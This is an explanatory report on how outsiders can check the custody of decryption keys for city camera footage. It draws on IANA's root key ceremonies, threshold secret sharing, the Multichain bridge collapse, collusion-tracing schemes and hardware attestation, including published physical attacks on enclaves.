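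4. A Verisign representative whom the participants know reads out the hash of the signing request, in person or over a loudspeaker phone, and they compare it with the file they have. Alternatively, the software checks that the request follows on from the previous one.
5. The HSM signs the working keys, and the administrator saves the result on portable media.
6. Three officers stay until the HSM is off. The participants then seal the cards and devices in tamper-evident bags and return them to the safes.

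IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) invites the public to watch the live broadcast, allows a few observers in the room, and recommends reading the draft script beforehand. A viewer who has read the script can spot a step that the participants skip or add.

The ceremony's files stay online afterwards. For the session of 12 August 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the draft script, the copy annotated on the day, footage from three audit cameras, and logs from the signing computer and the hardware security module (HSM). It also provides the complete operating system from the disc, with its hash. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025) describes that system as a custom version of Linux with key management tools, whose source code is public. The disc also contains a library from the HSM's manufacturer, and the HSM runs its own firmware, so the public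 source code covers only part of the code that runs during the ceremony.

### KSK-2024, from creation to first use

IANA had already generated a new KSK in April 2023 but never used it. Wessels and Arends (2026) explain that the HSMs had reached the end of their manufacturer's support, so the key would have outlived the supported hardware. IANA then switched to HSMs from another vendor. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* (2024) records that on 26 April 2024, in Culpeper, the participants introduced two new HSMs and four backup devices, two for each site, and generated KSK-2024.

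An HSM creates the key internally, and the administrator announces the fingerprint of the public key to the witnesses. The witnesses can publish the fingerprint themselves, which makes it hard for anyone to substitute another key later. The city could copy this step so that outsiders have a fingerprint to compare with the key in a camera.

The backups for El Segundo then had to travel across the country. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires that backups travel in signed and sealed bags, carried by people who already hold a trusted role. If anyone loses track of a backup on the way, IANA must treat the key as compromised and must not use it. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists the import at the second site for 17 July 2024, 82 days after the key's creation. A remote viewer can watch both sessions, but the evidence for the weeks in between consists of the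 bags, the logs and the couriers' statements.

IANA published the public half of KSK-2024 in January 2025 to give computers around the world time to receive it. The key has been signing the root zone since 11 October 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, with signatures produced in advance at the August ceremony. The logs of that ceremony show four signing runs, one to go ahead with the change and three to postpone or reverse it. An outsider can count how often the key signed during the session and read the purpose of each run.

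### Getting rid of the old key

The previous key, KSK-2017, is still valid but is no longer used for signing. IANA plans to revoke it in January 2027, remove it from the root zone in March, and delete it at a ceremony scheduled for 29 April 2027. The participants activate the HSM, delete the key, check that it is gone, make new backups that contain only current keys, and destroy the old backups. Each site has to do this separately. For the first root key, the deletions took place in May and August 2019.

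Outsiders also need to know what happened to old HSMs, because each one held the whole key. IANA listed two for destruction in April 2026 and two more in August. The devices are numbered, so an outsider can trace them through the published agendas. For example, HSM 5E arrived in May 2019, and the files of IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) include a destruction certificate for the device's critical components.

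Those files also contain scripts and footage of maintenance work on the two safes the day before, when nobody planned to use the key. Publishing records of routine visits makes the inventory more convincing, since key material could leak from a safe as easily on such a day as during a ceremony. The inventory still lists only known copies, and footage can't show that no others exist.

### A quorum that depends on a device and a drill

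Unlike a key made by DKG, KSK-2024 exists whole inside several HSMs. The officers' cards hold parts of the activation data, but no part of the key. When only two officers turn up, the HSM's programming prevents a signature. Somebody who extracted the key from the chip, or changed the firmware to accept two cards, would need no further help to sign. With a DKG key and a threshold of three, two shares would not be enough to sign, whatever the software does.

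The cards also stay in the operator's building, and an officer takes home only a metal key to a deposit box. IANA sets the PIN of every card to 11223344 and publishes it in a policy. At a debriefing in February 2024, somebody asked what use such a PIN was. *KSK Ceremony 52 Debrief Notes* (Foley, 2024) summarises the organisers' reply that they would do without a PIN if they could, because they rely on physical security for the cards.

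Staff can bypass the physical safeguards in an emergency. If the officers cannot attend and signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff film the event and drill open the deposit boxes. Officers can also send their keys ahead by courier if there is time. These rules make sense for the root zone, where expired signatures would cut off a large part of the internet. The organisers have had to improvise before. Wessels and Arends note that remote attendance replaced in-person ceremonies during the pandemic, and a single session in February 2021 covered nine months.

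In a camera network, the same rule would let the operator bypass the quorum. The operator would have the HSM, the cards and the drill in one building, so the officers' refusal would only delay it. An outsider should ask the city what happens if all nine custodians are unreachable. The system really needs five custodians only if the answer is that nobody can watch the recordings.

An early version of Estonia's internet voting system used a similar arrangement. A single decryption key in an HSM decrypted all ballots after enough election officials had inserted their "cryptosticks". Benaloh and colleagues observe that secrecy depends entirely on the device. Anyone who gets the key out, or gets the HSM to decrypt ballots that still carry voters' names, can see how people voted.

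### Ceremonies that need only one honest participant

Some ceremonies offer a much stronger guarantee, that the result is safe if at least one participant was honest. The cryptocurrency Zcash held one with six participants in 2016, and 87 people contributed to the first phase of its successor, which ended in 2018. Ethereum, another blockchain network, collected more than 141,000 contributions for its ceremony in 2023. These ceremonies produced lists of public numbers similar to the common reference string that silent setup requires.

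With the small numbers from earlier, the first participant picks 3 and publishes 2³ = 8 and 2^(3²) = 2⁹ = 6 modulo 23. The second picks 5, raises the 8 to the power of 5 and the 6 to the power of 5² = 25, and publishes the results, 16 and 9. These are 2⁴ and 2^(4²), because 3 · 5 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11. The secret behind the list is now 4, but nobody has computed it, because that would require combining the 3 and the 5. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can compute the secret if either participant has deleted their number.

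A sceptic who joins such a ceremony, contributes a number and deletes it does not need to trust that anyone else deleted theirs. Each additional participant makes the result safer, and participants have to behave well only until they have deleted their numbers.

This works because nobody ever needs the secret again. Custodians, however, have to keep their shares usable, and if one of the nine deletes its share in protest, the other eight can still form a quorum. A dishonest quorum is impossible only if at most four custodians are dishonest, so at least five must be honest. In general, at least *n* − *t* + 1 custodians must be honest. That number is 1 only when *t* = *n*, and then one careless custodian can make the whole archive unreadable by losing a share. The honest custodians also have to stay honest for as long as anybody keeps the footage.

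### How the fear of losing a key creates copies

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not count the votes in its 2025 election because one trustee's key was lost and the count required all three. According to the announcement quoted in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), this rule was meant to keep any two trustees from colluding to settle the outcome or read individual votes. Schneier reports that the association decided to repeat the election with a threshold of two out of three. One lost key would no longer stop the count, but two trustees could now collude in these ways.

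UCLouvain, a Belgian university, also used a protocol that required every trustee's key, and kept backups as a safeguard. Benaloh and colleagues describe the ceremony. The trustees came from different groups of voters and met in person, with help from outside experts. They worked on laptops without hard disks or network interfaces, which the organisers started from CDs. A short Python program generated the keys and saved them on USB sticks. Afterwards, the organisers turned off the laptops and destroyed the CDs, and the trustees compared the public keys on the election website with their own copies.

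These precautions meant that a secret key could leave the room on a stick but in few other ways. The plan called for several sticks, some holding spare copies of the secret keys. The trustees kept control of their keys, so the safety of a spare depended largely on the trustee who looked after it. Someone watching a film of the session could have counted the sticks, but not the copies that anyone made from them later.

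Franklin County, Idaho, used ElectionGuard in the 2022 general election. The trustees were ordinary citizens who operated devices with software already installed. Each device required its trustee's fingerprint, but after key generation the devices went into safes controlled by the election administrator. In case a device failed, the keys also went onto thumb drives stored with the devices, although ElectionGuard's threshold already tolerates some lost keys. Anyone who opened the safe and could read the drives would not have needed a fingerprint. Benaloh and colleagues conclude that the trustees' real influence was minimal. The stakes were low, since voters cast only 113 ballots and nobody kept a link between ballots and names. But all the keys of a threshold scheme ended up in storage controlled by one official, which could happen without anyone intending harm.

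Benaloh and colleagues trace the problem to how people assign blame. If a volunteer loses a key and the count fails, the public will mostly blame the organiser and the technology supplier. Both therefore have a strong incentive to arrange key generation so that they get copies of all the keys. They would want the copies to rescue the election from someone's mistake, but the copies would also let them read votes.

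This pressure would be stronger in a city. If IANA lost the KSK, it could generate another and wait for computers around the world to accept it, but a new key would not let a city read footage encrypted under the old one. After a murder trial collapsed because a recording could not be decrypted, someone would propose keeping a spare key in the mayor's safe.

The threshold is the better protection against loss. Suppose that each custodian has a 5 per cent chance of losing its share in a given year, independently of the others. A three-of-three gate then fails in about 14 per cent of years, and a two-of-three gate in 0.7 per cent. A five-of-nine gate fails only if at least five shares are lost in the same year, a chance of about one in 30,000. These figures assume that the custodians check their shares every year and replace the missing ones. IANA requires its recovery share holders to carry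 out such an annual inventory. If a city has nine custodians in different places and still keeps a complete backup key, it creates a permanent way around the quorum to guard against a very unlikely accident.

A city that insists on a backup can require a quorum to open that too. IANA encrypts the backups of its older HSMs with a storage key, and rebuilding that key takes five of the seven recovery share holders, more than the three officers needed to activate the HSM. But the city then has two ways to reach the same data, and outsiders have to examine both.

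### What a remote viewer can and cannot confirm

The following checklist assumes a ceremony as well documented as IANA's.

| Question | What a viewer can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Did the session follow the script? | The draft, the annotated copy and the film | Anything outside the cameras' view |
| Who took part? | Faces and names, and whatever participants publish themselves | Private agreements among them |
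| What software ran on the computer? | Whether the published disc image matches its hash, and what its source code does | The firmware of the computer and the HSM |
| Which public key came out? | Whether the fingerprint from the room matches the key now in use | A second key in the same cameras |
| How often did anyone use the key? | The operations in the session's logs | Use of a copy, or sessions without a record |
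| Where are the backups? | The listed devices and sealed bags, from one session to the next | Copies that nobody listed |
| Is the old key gone? | The deletion on film and the certificates of destruction | Copies made before the deletion |
| Can staff get round the quorum? | The written emergency rules | Whether they have done it secretly |

Most entries in the last column would be the same for someone in the room. An observer can inspect a seal up close and see what happens behind the cameras, but cannot look inside the HSM either. The observer's main advantage is independence from the operator. If the operator later edits the film or replaces the published key, an observer who wrote down the fingerprint at the time can prove it only to people who trust the observer more than the operator.

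## How can outsiders tell that the custodians are independent?

The threshold is a number of shares, but security depends on how many separate parties control them. Outsiders can find out who employs the custodians, who wrote their software and who can lock them out of their own machines. That evidence can show that the custodians aren't independent, but it can't rule out a private agreement.

### Multichain's key servers

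Multichain ran a bridge, a service that holds large deposits and moves cryptocurrency between blockchains. It said these deposits were protected by multi-party computation (MPC), which lets several machines compute a result together without revealing their secret inputs to one another. Each key server held a share of the signing key, and moving funds was supposed to require several servers.

On 21 May 2023, Chinese police detained Multichain's chief executive, Zhaojun, and took his computers, phones and hardware wallets. The team then contacted the people who operated the key servers. According to the company statement quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), somebody had revoked the operators' access, and all the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account.

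In early July, somebody moved about $130 million out of the bridge. Zhaojun's sister, who had access to the account, found a login from Kunming and transferred the remaining assets to her own wallets. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* puts her transfer at around $107 million, while DL News' *Crypto bridge Multichain says it’s ceasing operations after CEO and sister arrested* puts it at $220 million. Police detained her too, and Multichain closed.

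It is unclear who made the first transfer. Blockworks' *Multichain* blames Zhaojun and his sister but also says she discovered it, and DL News treats it as unexplained. The sister's own transfer is better evidence about the threshold, because with one account's login details she could move assets that should have needed several signers.

Security researcher Mikko Ohtamaa told DL News that outsiders could easily have found out that the bridge relied on a single cloud account or legal entity. He thinks auditors should examine the legal entities behind the keys as well as the code, and consider how easily someone could seize the keys by force.

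Outsiders may not find it easy to tell whether custodians are independent. A server's network address usually identifies the cloud provider but not the account holder. The operators also had working access until somebody revoked it, so an auditor who asked whether they could log in would have been reassured. The auditor would have learned more by asking who paid for each server and who could lock the operator out. An independent operator could have answered with an invoice and the account's list of administrators.

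A city could also run a drill in which it switches off every account and machine it controls, and five custodians then try to open a test recording. If they succeed, they don't need the city's equipment to open recordings. The city could still have copies of their shares, but an arrangement like Multichain's would fail the drill.

### How much a shared dependence costs

Suppose each of the nine custodians has a 5 per cent chance of becoming corrupt, independently of the others. There are 126 ways to choose five custodians out of nine, so the chance that exactly five are corrupt is 126 · 0.05⁵ · 0.95⁴, or 0.0032 per cent. The chance that five or more are corrupt is 0.0033 per cent.

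If all nine depend on one cloud account or one program, and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of taking that over, the chance of a corrupt quorum is about 5 per cent. That is 1,500 times higher, although the gate still has nine shares and a threshold of five. Partial overlaps also raise the risk a great deal:

| Arrangement | Fewest separate parties that can open a recording | Chance of a corrupt quorum |
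|---|---|---|
| Nine separate custodians | 5 | 0.0033% |
| Three accounts with three custodians each | 2 | 0.7% |
| Four custodians on one account, five separate | 2 | 1.1% |
| Five or more custodians on one account | 1 | 5% |

The figures assume a 5 per cent chance that each account is taken over and that each separate custodian is corrupt. When four custodians share an account, whoever takes it over needs only one of the other five custodians, and the chance that at least one of those five is corrupt is 23 per cent.

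Raising the threshold to seven would not help if all nine custodians run the same program, because whoever controls the program gets every share. Making the program safer does help, but even with a 0.1 per cent chance of compromise, a shared program would still be about 30 times as dangerous as nine independent custodians.

Outsiders can test a five-of-nine gate by checking that no single employer, program or account covers more than four of the custodians. The city therefore needs at least three of each.

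### Where independence can fail

Custodians who are independent in one respect may depend on the same party in another.

| Layer | How one party can get five shares | What an outsider can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A superior orders five custodians to cooperate | Contracts, sources of funding, and who can dismiss each custodian |
| Jurisdiction | A court orders five custodians to hand over their shares, or police seize them | Where each custodian is based and where each device is |
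| Software | A supplier's update copies the shares | Who wrote each custodian's program, and the hash of the installed version |
| Hardware | One flaw exposes the keys in every device of the same model | Models, serial numbers and purchase records |
| Hosting | An account holder copies the servers or locks the custodians out | Invoices and lists of administrators |
| Custody of the device | Whoever can open the safe uses the devices inside | Locations, access logs and unannounced visits |

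Documents such as invoices are better evidence of dependence than of independence. If one invoice shows that the city pays for five custodians' servers, those five are not independent. But even if nine custodians each have their own invoice, somebody could be reimbursing them privately, or five of them could have given the same technician their passwords.

The city's custodians have different employers but are all in the same country, so one new law could force all of them to cooperate. To prevent that, the city would have to keep no more than four of the nine shares in any one country, which would put at least five abroad. Few cities would want foreign institutions making decisions about their street cameras, so this layer will probably remain weak.

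The key holders in the Swiss internet voting system are independent on one layer but not on others. As Benaloh and colleagues describe it, Swiss Post holds four keys on four machines called control components, which run Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu and Windows. A flaw in one operating system does not automatically give an attacker all four keys, but three of the systems are versions of Linux and may share a flaw. Since decryption needs every key, the Windows machine would still protect the votes against an attack that works only on Linux. In a five-of-nine gate, by contrast, an attacker who could break into five Linux machines would not need the other four.

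Several teams of experts operate the components, but all of them seem to work under the authority of Swiss Post. Running the components on different operating systems does not protect against an instruction from management. The cantons, which organise the elections, generate further keys on offline laptops, which may add some human independence. Benaloh and colleagues could not establish who supplies the cantons' software and hardware, and if Swiss Post does, much of this benefit is lost.

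Custodians also need to recognise improper requests. Benaloh and colleagues found that election trustees rarely can. Local volunteers generally lack the tools and training, and mostly press the buttons they are told to. If a curious election authority asked for a few extra decryptions, probably nobody would notice. In Franklin County, the trustees did not keep their own devices.

Ideally, trustees would bring devices and software they chose themselves and inspect everything they are asked to decrypt. Benaloh and colleagues know of no election where this happens, and consider replacing the human trustees with enclaves.

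An auditor can test custodians' judgement by sending them a request with an obvious defect, such as a warrant for the wrong camera, and counting the refusals. If a quorum approves the request, requiring a quorum gives little protection, even if no custodian is corrupt. The auditor should use staged footage so that an approval doesn't release real recordings.

### Why secret collusion leaves no mark

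Even nine independent custodians can secretly pool their shares, and the published records would look the same. In the small example with a threshold of two, custodians 1 and 2 could use their shares, 2 and 6, to calculate the private key, 9, and sell it.

If a whistleblower later finds the 9 on the buyer's computer, it will not identify the sellers, because any two of the three custodians could have calculated it. Finding a share would not identify them either, because custodians 1 and 2 can calculate custodian 3's share (2·6 − 2 = 10) and sell it to cast suspicion on an innocent colleague.

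*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) describes an even more discreet way to collude. The colluders can use secure multiparty computation to decrypt a recording together without any of them learning the key or another's share, so one who later regrets the deal has no evidence to show a court.

Cryptographers have two main answers to this problem. Threshold traitor tracing identifies a seller from a leaked decryption program, and secret sharing with snitching lets colluders prove one another's guilt.

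### Threshold traitor tracing

In *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem assume that five or more custodians build a decoder, a program that decrypts whatever the buyer gives it. A whistleblower gets hold of the decoder and passes it to a tracer. The tracer can run the decoder on specially prepared inputs to identify at least one of the custodians who built it, without having to understand the code.

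The method gives each custodian a long list of keys. Each numbered position on the list has either a left key or a right key, in a secret pattern that differs from custodian to custodian. Each ciphertext uses one random position and has a left half and a right half. Each custodian works on the half that fits its key for that position.

In the small example, left and right keys can work together at a position where custodian 1 has a left key and custodian 2 has a right key. The setup picks two secret divisors, 3 for left and 5 for right. Custodian 1's share, 2, becomes 2/3, which is 8 modulo 11. Custodian 2's share, 6, becomes 6/5, which is 10 modulo 11. The camera picks the random number 2, as before, and calculates the left half, (2³)² = 18, and the right half, (2⁵)² = 12, both modulo 23. Custodian 1 computes 18⁸ = 16 and custodian 2 computes 12¹⁰ = 2, also modulo 23. These are the same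 partial results as in ordinary threshold decryption, and they combine to the same mask, 13.

To trace a decoder, the tracer replaces the right half with a random number. If the makers have only left keys at this position, their decoder can't detect the change and behaves as usual, so a change in behaviour shows that at least one maker has a right key. Makers who have both kinds can program the decoder to behave either way. Repeating the test at every position gives the tracer a pattern of lefts and rights that matches the makers' own patterns wherever those agree. The makers' patterns come from a fingerprinting code, which ensures that the tracer can identify at least one maker from the result and, except with negligible probability, won't accuse an innocent custodian.

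Ciphertexts stay small, but the custodians' key lists are long and grow roughly with the square of the number of custodians. This is manageable for nine custodians. A more serious drawback is that a single setup procedure creates all the custodians' keys and the secret tracing key. Unless the custodians can run this procedure jointly, the city needs a trusted dealer again.

The tracing key causes a further problem because only the authority that holds it can trace, as Canard, Papon and Phan (2025) point out in *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption*. Canard, Papon and Phan (2026) call such an authority an undesirable single point of failure in a system meant to distribute trust, and propose a scheme that lets anyone trace.

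Tracing can miss colluders who keep the decoder to themselves and offer an anonymous decryption service instead, because they can shut the service down if they notice a test input. Boneh and colleagues argue that this service would not appeal to buyers in financial markets, because the colluders would see the secret first and could trade on it themselves. That argument is much weaker for camera footage, since someone who wants to know where an ex-partner went may not mind that the custodians have also seen the clip. Custodians can also decrypt a recording and sell the video file, which leaves no decoder to trace.

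Bormet, Faust and Othman (2026) show that existing tracing methods are inherently vulnerable when the buyer of a decoder is an insider. In *Threshold Traitor Tracing with Partial-Insider Resilience*, Bormet and Othman (2026) warn that colluders can use partial results published in normal operation to escape tracing or frame honest custodians. A city that publishes its custodians' partial results so that others can check them would therefore need one of the newer schemes.

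Tracing a single colluder may also not be enough if the other four keep their posts. Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026) present a scheme that can identify almost as many colluders as the threshold, but its security proof assumes an ideal form of program obfuscation, so it is a theoretical result for now.

### Secret sharing with snitching

Dziembowski and colleagues want collusion to give at least one colluder proof of the others' guilt. Their method relies on hash functions, which an ordinary computer evaluates quickly but which are slow to compute under secure multiparty computation (MPC). If opening a secret takes an enormous number of hashes, the colluders cannot compute them all under MPC, so one of them has to compute some alone and ends up with evidence against the others.

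In the version where all *n* custodians must take part, the scheme works as follows:

1. Each custodian picks a random number and keeps it secret. The dealer, which in the city's case could be the camera, picks a much shorter one.
2. Using MPC, they combine the custodians' numbers into one long number, append the dealer's short one, and publish the hash of the result. They repeat this many times, for example 128 times.
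3. The dealer encrypts the secret under a key that depends on all the short numbers.
4. For a lawful opening, the custodians send their numbers to one person, who combines them and tries every possible short number until the hashes match.

If someone presents an input that produces one of the published hashes before the opening is lawful, they have proof of collusion. An honest custodian keeps its random number secret, so even the dealer and all the other custodians together cannot produce such an input to frame it. The judge can be a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the custodians' deposits and confiscates them when it receives a valid proof.

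The threshold version splits the secret twice and runs a two-party copy of the scheme for every ordered pair of custodians, including each custodian paired with itself, so nine custodians need 81 copies. With 128 repetitions, sharing one secret takes 10,368 hashes under MPC. That may be acceptable for a sealed bid in an auction, but a camera that creates a new key for every short interval could hardly involve all nine custodians each time.

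Long storage also makes lawful openings require more computation. In the version for all *n* custodians, an opening takes about eight times as many hashes as the colluders could compute under MPC before that date. This number can be modest for a bid that stays secret for an hour, but colluders who want to open camera footage may have months or years, so the puzzles must be harder. A city also couldn't simply protect its long-term private key this way, because the first lawful opening would reveal the key and make later proofs worthless.

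Dziembowski and colleagues state that the scheme offers no protection if one party controls a quorum of shares. Such a party can open the secret alone, so there is no accomplice who could report it. Snitching would not have helped Multichain's customers, and a city can't use it as a substitute for checking who controls the shares.

The 2024 scheme also does not protect against colluders who let a trusted third party do the calculation for them. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) extend the protection to this case and remove the need for honest custodians to compute hashes under MPC.

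### Will anyone snitch, and how large must the penalty be?

Proof of collusion is useful only if a colluder wants to hand it in. In *Breaking Omertà*, Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) study "smart collusion", in which colluders set up an agreement that automatically punishes anyone who betrays the others. They prove that no whistleblowing protocol can be unconditionally secure against such colluders, even if it keeps the whistleblower anonymous and identifies everyone involved. They also construct a protocol that needs only a small deposit from each custodian and still works when the colluders back their agreement with deposits roughly *t* times larger, where *t* is the quorum size. In a five-of-nine gate, the colluders would have to risk more than about five times the official deposit to be sure of one another's silence.

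The deposit must also exceed the profit. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *When One Leak Pays Forever* that if a single leak keeps paying, the penalty must cover the value of everything the leak exposes, including data the system has not yet collected.

Suppose a month of the city's footage is worth $10,000 to a buyer and the custodians use the same key for five years. A leak in the first month can open 60 months of footage, worth $600,000, so five colluders must each have at least $120,000 at stake. If the city changes the key every month and deletes footage and old shares after three months, one leak opens at most about three months of footage, and each colluder needs only $6,000 at stake.

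These amounts assume that every leak is detected. If only one in ten is, the penalties must be ten times larger, and secret collusion in an ordinary threshold scheme may never be detected. A deposit also does little to deter a custodian who is obeying a court order or selling to a government that can refund the loss.

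## What does hardware attestation prove, and when does it fail?

Tracing and penalties discourage custodians from misusing their shares. A city could also put the shares into hardware that does only what one published program allows, so that a dishonest custodian can't access them. Outsiders would then need to know which program the hardware is running. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the program.

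The same kind of hardware could stop the detection server's administrator from copying frames before they are encrypted. The detector would run in an enclave, an isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The administrator would then find only encrypted data in the server's memory.

### How attestation works

Suppose a journalist wants to check that the city's server is running the published detector.

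1. When the server loads the program, the processor calculates a hash of it, called the measurement. Any change to the program changes the measurement.
2. The journalist sends the server a new random number.
3. The program passes this number to the processor and can add data of its own, such as a public key.
4. The processor puts the measurement, the firmware version, the security settings and the program's data into a report and signs it.
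5. The journalist checks the signature, looks for the random number in the report, and compares the measurement with the hash of the published program.

Without the random number, the server could answer with a report from last year.

The signature is convincing because it traces back to a key that the chip's maker has certified. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for TDX, Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines. An Intel-supplied enclave creates the attestation key, which signs the reports. A second Intel enclave signs the attestation key with a certification key unique to the machine, and Intel issues a certificate for the certification key. The journalist needs only Intel's root certificate to check the whole chain. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects virtual machines, while Intel's older SGX protects selected parts of a program.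 The word "enclave" covers all three.

A valid attestation report is evidence that a genuine chip started a program with a known hash. The report doesn't by itself show that this is the program reviewers examined, and it contains nothing about where the machine is or who can open its case.

The journalist has checked only the machine that answered. The city could run the attested program on one server for journalists and send the video to another, so the cameras should check the report too. In the third step, the program creates a key pair inside the enclave and adds the public key to the report. The cameras then encrypt their footage with that key, so only the attested program can read it.

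### HSMs, enclaves and TPMs

Benaloh and colleagues consider three kinds of hardware for guarding election keys: enclaves, HSMs, and trusted platform modules (TPMs), which are small security chips in most commercial PCs.

| Device | What it protects | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| HSM | Keys, even from someone who has the device in their hands | High cost, complicated operation, often only a fixed set of commands |
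| Enclave | Any program and the data it is working on | Weaker physical protection, a long history of side channels, loss of all contents when the power goes off |
| TPM | Evidence of which software a computer has started | No protection for the data that the software is working on |

A TPM in the detection server would let outsiders check that the server had started the right software, but it would not hide the frames from an administrator. HSMs suit the custodians' shares, which are small and rarely needed. Many HSMs can't run a DKG as delivered, though custom firmware can often add that ability. The most expensive models can run arbitrary programs in their own enclaves. The detector has to process video all day, so it needs an enclave in an ordinary server.

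### Enclaves as custodians

Benaloh and colleagues outline a design in which enclaves on several machines, all running the same open-source program, replace the human trustees of an election. An election administrator passes messages between the enclaves and must publish every attestation.

Each enclave creates a signature key, and the administrator gives every enclave the others' public keys. Each enclave then attests to the list it has received. If the administrator had substituted false keys to read the shares in transit, the published lists would reveal it.

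The enclaves run a distributed key generation (DKG) protocol. Each one then attests to the resulting public key and attests that it has deleted every share it handled except the one it needs later.

**Decryption.** The enclaves decrypt whatever the administrator submits and record each operation.

After the count, the administrator orders the enclaves to erase their shares. Each enclave attests to the erasure and to a full list of its decryptions up to that moment.

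Anyone can then compare the lists with what the election required. If the audit succeeds and a quorum of the devices work as specified, the listed decryptions are the only ones that took place. Benaloh and colleagues call this "privacy verifiability". Human trustees can't offer it because outsiders can't tell whether a person has kept a secret copy. An enclave can attest that no copy exists because its program has no command for making one and the hardware prevents anyone else from doing so.

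The administrator could try to avoid the final attestation by reporting an enclave as broken and setting it aside. The design therefore requires the other enclaves to change their shares after every reported failure, which makes the missing enclave's share useless. They also refresh their shares regularly, in case an attacker is extracting them one by one.

For a city, the main limitation is that these enclaves can't distinguish proper requests from improper ones. An official who asks for an ex-partner's movements gets the footage, and the public finds out only from the record. The city could write a program that computes a partial result only after five of nine human custodians have signed the request. The custodians would then judge the requests, while the hardware would prevent them from accessing the shares and record each use.

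Unlike an election, a camera network also runs indefinitely. The nearest equivalent to an election's end would be to create a new key every month and have the enclaves erase their shares of each key when that month's footage expires. Outsiders would get a final list for each month, but only after the retention period.

### Restoring an old state

An enclave loses its contents when the computer loses power. Its program can save an encrypted copy to disk, but the operator controls the disk and can later supply an older copy.

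Suppose an enclave saves its state when its record lists 12 openings. The operator requests a 13th, gets the footage, switches the enclave off and restarts it from the saved copy. The enclave's record again lists only 12 openings, and the enclave attests to it with a genuine signature. Benaloh and colleagues warn that such rollback attacks let someone use a key without leaving a record.

Their design avoids the rollback problem by never restoring an enclave. If one fails, the others exclude it, start a replacement and give it a new share. In a five-of-nine gate, this works as long as five enclaves are still running. If a power cut stops all nine, nobody can read the archive again. An election needs its enclaves for a month or so, but a city would need them for years, so the city should put them in several buildings. A city that keeps them in one room will want saved copies in case they all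 stop, which makes rollback possible again. Researchers are also working on general services that detect rollbacks.

### The physical attacks of 2025

Enclaves store their data, encrypted, in the computer's ordinary memory chips. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that require opening the computer and placing a small device between the processor and the memory. Battering RAM and WireTap work on DDR4, an older generation of memory, and Keysight (2025) gives their costs. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes the third attack, which works on DDR5, the memory that current servers use.

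| Attack | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | Reading and changing data in Intel SGX enclaves, and false attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Forged Intel SGX reports that look genuine |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | The certification key of a fully updated Intel server, forged SGX and TDX reports, and signing keys from a virtual machine under AMD SEV-SNP |

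Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues managed with second-hand parts and simple tools.

The attacks exploit a trade-off in the design of server processors. If a processor writes the same data to the same memory address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times, so an observer can recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers varied the encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version can protect up to a terabyte.

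Chuang and colleagues also tested their attack on real services. They passed Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors with a report from a different computer, while their own workload ran without protection. In Secret, a blockchain network meant to keep transactions confidential, every validator's enclave holds the same master key, so breaking one enclave gave them the key to the whole network. If each enclave had held only a share of the key, they would have had to break a quorum of enclaves.

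Neither chip maker treats these attacks as flaws to repair. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps them out of scope, as Intel did with the two earlier attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. In response to the earlier attacks, Intel recommended a stronger memory protection mode, available on newer processors, against attacks like Battering RAM. But according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change how current processors encrypt memory.

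Intel can revoke stolen keys, as it did in November 2025 for a bot that forged attestation reports with the TEE.fail method. Verifiers that had not downloaded the revocation list since 9 November still accepted the forgeries, as did the sample verification tool that came with the bot.

### What a stolen key can do

The Schnorr proof from the section on key generation shows why a forged report passes. The proof becomes a signature if the signer includes the message in the hash that produces the challenge. Suppose a server's private attestation key is 3, so its public key is 2³ = 8, and someone has stolen the private key.

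The thief writes a report containing the measurement the journalist expects and the journalist's random number. Then the thief picks 4 and calculates 2⁴ = 16. If the hash gives the challenge 7, the answer is 4 + 7·3 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11. The journalist computes 2³ = 8 and 16 · 8⁷, which is also 8 modulo 23, and accepts the report.

Real processors use different signature schemes, but a valid signature shows only that the signer knew the key. Someone with the key could produce the report on a laptop while the city's server runs a detector that saves every frame.

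Revoking a stolen key helps only after someone has discovered the theft. Checking the machines' identities helps a little earlier. Intel's certificates contain a number unique to each processor, so if one stolen key stands in for nine custodians' enclaves, an outsider can detect it by finding the same number nine times. To avoid this, the attacker needs keys from several machines, which is not much harder for an operator who owns all nine.

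### When the operator is the suspect

The makers' position makes some sense for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider. The provider's guards keep strangers out, and the enclave protects against hackers and curious administrators. But in a monitoring system, outsiders want protection from the operator, who often owns the building and the server and can enter the server room.

Chuang and colleagues point out that enclave makers rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use enclaves so that nobody has to trust the operator. If the city runs the detector in its own basement, a valid report is weak evidence that the city hasn't tampered with it. The report is still useful evidence against tampering by a hacker or a junior administrator who can't enter the server room.

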